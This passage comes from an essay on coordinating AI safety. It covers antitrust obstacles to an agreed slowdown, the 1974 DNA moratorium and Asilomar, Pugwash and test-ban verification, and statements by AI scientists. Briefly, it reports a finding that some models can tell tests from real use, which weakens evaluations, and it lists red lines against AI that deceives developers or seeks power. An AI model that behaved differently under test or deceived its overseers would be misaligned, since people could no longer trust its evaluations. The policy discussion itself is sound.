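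Other specialists think the companies already have enough freedom. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether an agreement to slow AI needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies or prompt review letters. One cited a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards, which fairly describes what the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing.

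These experts are probably right about tests and standards, which companies can often share under existing law. They are less convincing about an agreed delay. One of them noted that the 1978 engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. Agency guidance cannot overturn a Supreme Court decision or stop customers from suing. A binding slowdown would therefore probably need action by Congress or a government-sponsored agreement, even if most other safety work did not.

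The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill at one stage of the 2026 negotiations. No exemption had become law when the consumers sued in September, and in mid-November experts were still debating whether there should be one.

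An antitrust waiver would not make every company want to join an agreement to slow down. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compares such an agreement to the oil producers' cartel and doubts that it will happen, partly because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to take part.

An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed in Europe, where the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Constantin observed that the companies had nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent. Since 2004, companies there have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but it does not have to answer, and its guidance does not bind courts.

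The Commission's 2021 decision suggests that it would accept joint work on testing methods but look closely at any promise to hold back a better product. European law can excuse a restrictive agreement that improves products or technical progress, if customers receive a fair share of the benefit and some competition remains. AI companies might argue that a short delay to fix a dangerous fault meets this test. An open-ended slowdown would be much harder to defend under this test, because customers would have to wait for better models without knowing when they would arrive.

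## Agreements among scientists, from Asilomar to AI

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with DNA. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until scientists met seven months later to decide how to resume. The eleven represented no government or company, and because they were not competing to sell anything, antitrust law, a concern for AI developers today, was not an obstacle. Scientists have since tried to agree on the dangers of AI, but few of them control the work they are worried about.

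### A pause on gene splicing

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. He called Berg to object, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

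Two years later other researchers got bacteria to copy frog DNA, which suggested that bacteria could copy almost any gene. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and his committee published its letter on July 26, 1974. The committee asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new types of antibiotic resistance, and attaching genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

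In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most wanted to resume the research under rules that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels:

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
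|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates a mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, and bacteria that survive poorly outside |
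| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria |

They also agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly infectious germs or genes for toxins. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines with similar restrictions. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

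### Why the scientists complied

Nearly everyone who could do recombinant DNA experiments depended on public money. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, later described basic biomedical research as "a high-risk activity dependent on public funds". In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he adds that the NIH also supported some European laboratories, while the Medical Research Council paid for much of the British work. An American researcher who ignored the guidelines could lose the grant that paid for the laboratory.

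The moratorium came before the guidelines, so the threat of losing a grant cannot fully explain it. Another reason is that the people asking for restraint were giving something up themselves. Berg had already held back his own experiments, and the letter's signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the work on copying genes in bacteria. A leading researcher who paused could also expect his closest rivals to pause, because several of them had signed the letter.

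The scientists also gave up fairly little. The moratorium covered only some experiments, and they knew that a conference would soon reconsider it. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that participants wanted the research to continue and did not want others to write the rules. Outside regulation was a real possibility. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none became law.

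The experiments turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979. According to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of them by 2004 without any documented harm to public health. The agreement was therefore never tested in the hardest case, where research proves both dangerous and valuable. Scientists would then have had to give up the research for years or for good, and some would probably have refused.

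The agreement also did not cover deliberate harm. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session at Asilomar not to discuss military uses of gene splicing, which the Soviet Union was then secretly exploring. The precautions would have done little to stop a government that wanted to make a more dangerous germ.

### The race to make insulin

Commercial interest in the research began shortly before the moratorium. In June 1974 Cohen described the basic method to Stanford's licensing office as an invention. The university applied for a patent on his and Boyer's behalf that November, less than four months after the letter they had both signed was published. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that some Stanford colleagues disliked how this looked, and that Berg worried news of the patent would derail the talks on safety. Cohen later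 defended the patent by saying that Stanford would require companies that licensed it to follow the NIH guidelines.

Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech with a young investor in April 1976. Three groups were soon racing to copy the insulin gene so that bacteria could make insulin for people with diabetes. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on February 4 but kept studying the resulting bacteria for several weeks before destroying them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's UCSF laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

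Genentech found a legal way around the guidelines. Copying natural human DNA required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, because the DNA might contain unknown viruses. The company instead paid chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, which the guidelines did not cover. By September 1978 its bacteria were producing human insulin. A competing Harvard team had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in Britain.

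This was partly a success for the guidelines, since a gene that chemists had built themselves could not contain a hidden virus. The rules had made the safer method the quicker one. AI rules could have the same effect or the opposite one. For example, a limit on the computing power used in training would encourage developers to find algorithms that produce equally dangerous models with fewer chips, which is harder to detect.

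Historians and scientists disagree about why companies followed the NIH guidelines, which bound only institutions that received NIH funding. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies used their powers to make the few private laboratories comply, whereas Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that companies complied voluntarily. Both accounts may be true, because a company that needed government approval to sell a drug had good reason to comply voluntarily.

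Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops. The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had raised the concerns themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. Later disputes involved economic self-interest and ethical conflicts that no meeting of experts could resolve. AI involves both, and many of its leading researchers own shares in the companies they would be restraining.

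### Physicists across the Cold War

Asilomar worked because scientists could change their own behaviour, whereas the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists who wanted to change what governments did. The first took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where a Canadian-American businessman paid for 22 scientists from both Cold War blocs and elsewhere to discuss nuclear weapons. Participants attend as individuals and speak mostly off the record, according to Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025).

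Supporters often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed "black boxes" that would record ground tremors on each other's territory (British Pugwash, 2025). But the boxes would have been most useful for detecting underground tests, which the treaty allowed. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel calls the agreement an environmental treaty rather than an arms control one, because it reduced fallout while testing continued underground. Soviet leaders would not accept the eight or more inspections a year that the Americans wanted.

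There is better evidence that scientists influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. At the Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued for such defences. American scientists replied that a determined enemy could overwhelm them by building more missiles. After further private meetings that year, Millionshchikov became more sympathetic to this argument. He and fellow physicist Lev Artsimovich then helped persuade their government, according to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*.

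Much of this persuasion took place outside the main conferences. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, finds that Pugwash was valuable for making contacts but that the scientists needed a smaller forum to influence policy. They created an American-Soviet study group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig credits Pugwash and the study group with a radical change in the Soviet position on missile defence.

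That may be too generous. Few records survive of what Soviet leaders heard from their scientists, and the leaders had other reasons to accept limits. Their defences worked poorly, they wanted an agreement with the United States, and American officials were making the same argument to them directly. The scientists probably helped most by familiarising Soviet leaders with the idea before it became convenient. In a 1972 draft report, Millionshchikov also credited Pugwash with the Biological Weapons Convention, which his government was already preparing to violate.

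Scientists had a more visible effect in 1986, when they started monitoring a nuclear test site before their governments had agreed to do so. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Ronald Reagan would not join him, and opponents of a ban said that the Soviet Union could hide underground explosions. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed a private laboratory to detect them. He said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," but he spent a weekend getting permission after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, offered him an agreement in Moscow in May 1986.

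American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan that July and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who took part in the project, describe it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*. The team chose instruments that recorded high-frequency tremors, which help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. In August the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree, and in 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It has never formally taken effect, but according to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has observed it since 1998.

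The participants have some reason to overstate their influence. Gorbachev's political reforms and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. But the stations did more than another joint statement could have to weaken the argument that nobody could verify a ban. The scientists also succeeded because each government let them in. Velikhov had influence with Gorbachev, and the Americans had contacts in the Reagan administration who sped up the export permits for their equipment.

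### What AI scientists have agreed

AI researchers have deliberately followed the example of Asilomar. In January 2017 a group met at the same conference centre and drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman both endorsed the list. It set no levels of risk and included no request to stop any experiment, so the two could sign and continue to compete.

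An open letter in March 2023 resembled the 1974 moratorium more closely. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI. No leading company paused. Berg's 1974 letter had only eleven signatories, but they included people whose own laboratories would have to stop.

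The closest AI equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have been among the leading participants. The first four meetings, between October 2023 and July 2025, produced increasingly specific statements:

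| Meeting | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Governments should require developers to register the most powerful systems, and companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers |
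| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies and pay for independent research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and countries should agree on limits that they can verify |

It is hard to identify a decision that any government or company made because of these statements. Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies including Zhipu, OpenAI and Google promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks, which resemble the scientists' red lines. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published policies of that kind in 2023. In official talks on AI since then, China and the United States have also discussed incidents and human control, without crediting the scientists. As with missile defence, the scientists' influence may only become clear when officials open their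 records or write memoirs.

Some of the Chinese participants have access to their government. In June 2024 Xi publicly replied to a letter from Yao, a rare honour for a scientist. That access could also limit what they say. The Soviet government, for example, tried to control its Pugwash delegates, and at least one worked for the KGB. A Western participant cannot easily tell a colleague's own opinion from an official position, although both are worth knowing.

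The Singapore Consensus on research priorities, which also had American and Chinese contributors, is broader and less political. The first version followed a conference in April 2025 and divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Nobody promised to fund the research, and there is no clear sign that any company has changed its research plans as a result.

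Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the Bletchley summit as a common summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries, including China. It found that AI abilities were improving quickly but unevenly, and that some models could distinguish tests from real use, which makes their test results less reliable. The report does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part but also lets them accept the evidence without acting on it. The American government supported the first edition but not the second.

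A shared summary of the evidence could still be useful in a dispute. If the American and Chinese governments had to decide whether an AI intrusion was an accident, they might get help from experts in both countries who had already agreed on how such failures happen. But the report comes out about once a year, so it cannot establish the facts of a particular incident in time.

### Papers by American and Chinese researchers

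Joint research gives American and Chinese scientists a more regular reason to talk. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of these papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period. Chinese researchers are also the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors in AI safety, having overtaken the British in 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

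These figures count papers, so they are a poor measure of trust. If a Chinese student at an American university goes home and keeps writing papers with a former supervisor, those papers add to the total, even if the two have never discussed how their governments might cooperate. Such contacts can still be valuable later, as the Pugwash contacts were for Doty's study group.

American policy has made such contacts harder:

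- From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics for hiding Chinese ties. Several cases collapsed, but they made others wary of working with Chinese colleagues.
- Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military modernisation.
- A 2022 law keeps researchers who belong to certain foreign recruitment programmes out of projects with federal funding.
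- When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

Visa policy has also been unpredictable. In May 2025 the State Department announced it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, and three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 of them. A student choosing where to do a five-year doctorate may prefer a country whose rules are less likely to change.

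Universities add their own checks. Bucknall and colleagues explain that academics may have to consider how others could misuse their results, look into a partner's military links, and consult sanctions lists and export controls. Few of these checks consider the details of the technology, so a university could treat a harmless paper on how to define an AI incident much like a study of how models attack computer networks. Clearer guidance on AI safety would let universities approve harmless work quickly and spend their time on riskier research.

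### How far academics can reach

The AI researchers who most resemble the biologists of 1974 now work for companies. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. Few universities can afford to train anything comparable, so a professor who promises not to build a dangerous model usually gives up nothing. Private investors and customers pay for the work of Anthropic and OpenAI, so no public funder has the power over these companies that the NIH had over molecular biologists.

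A regulator can supply some of that power. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Union published in 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it commit to assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, largely because following the code is a simple way to show they comply with European law. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it. Bengio probably had more direct influence on companies through this code than through any joint statement, although it covers only what they do in the European market.

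Academics could also repeat what the seismologists did in Kazakhstan. An American and a Chinese university might each attach monitoring devices to a small cluster of ordinary chips, declare what the chips were computing and let the other side look for undeclared work. Neither would need a frontier model, and a failed test would be as informative as a successful one. Both governments would have to permit the visits and the export of the equipment. A demonstration would give sceptical officials more concrete evidence than a proposal could, though it would not prove that inspectors could monitor a huge data centre whose owner wanted to deceive them.

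Scientists inside the companies have the most direct power, since a developer cannot train a frontier model if enough of its specialists refuse to work on it. But while Berg and his colleagues had secure university posts and could speak freely, a company researcher who objects may lose a job and a large shareholding, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from explaining why. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 helped to start a public argument about slowing down. Stopping a project would have required many of his colleagues to join him, along with their counterparts at competing companies.
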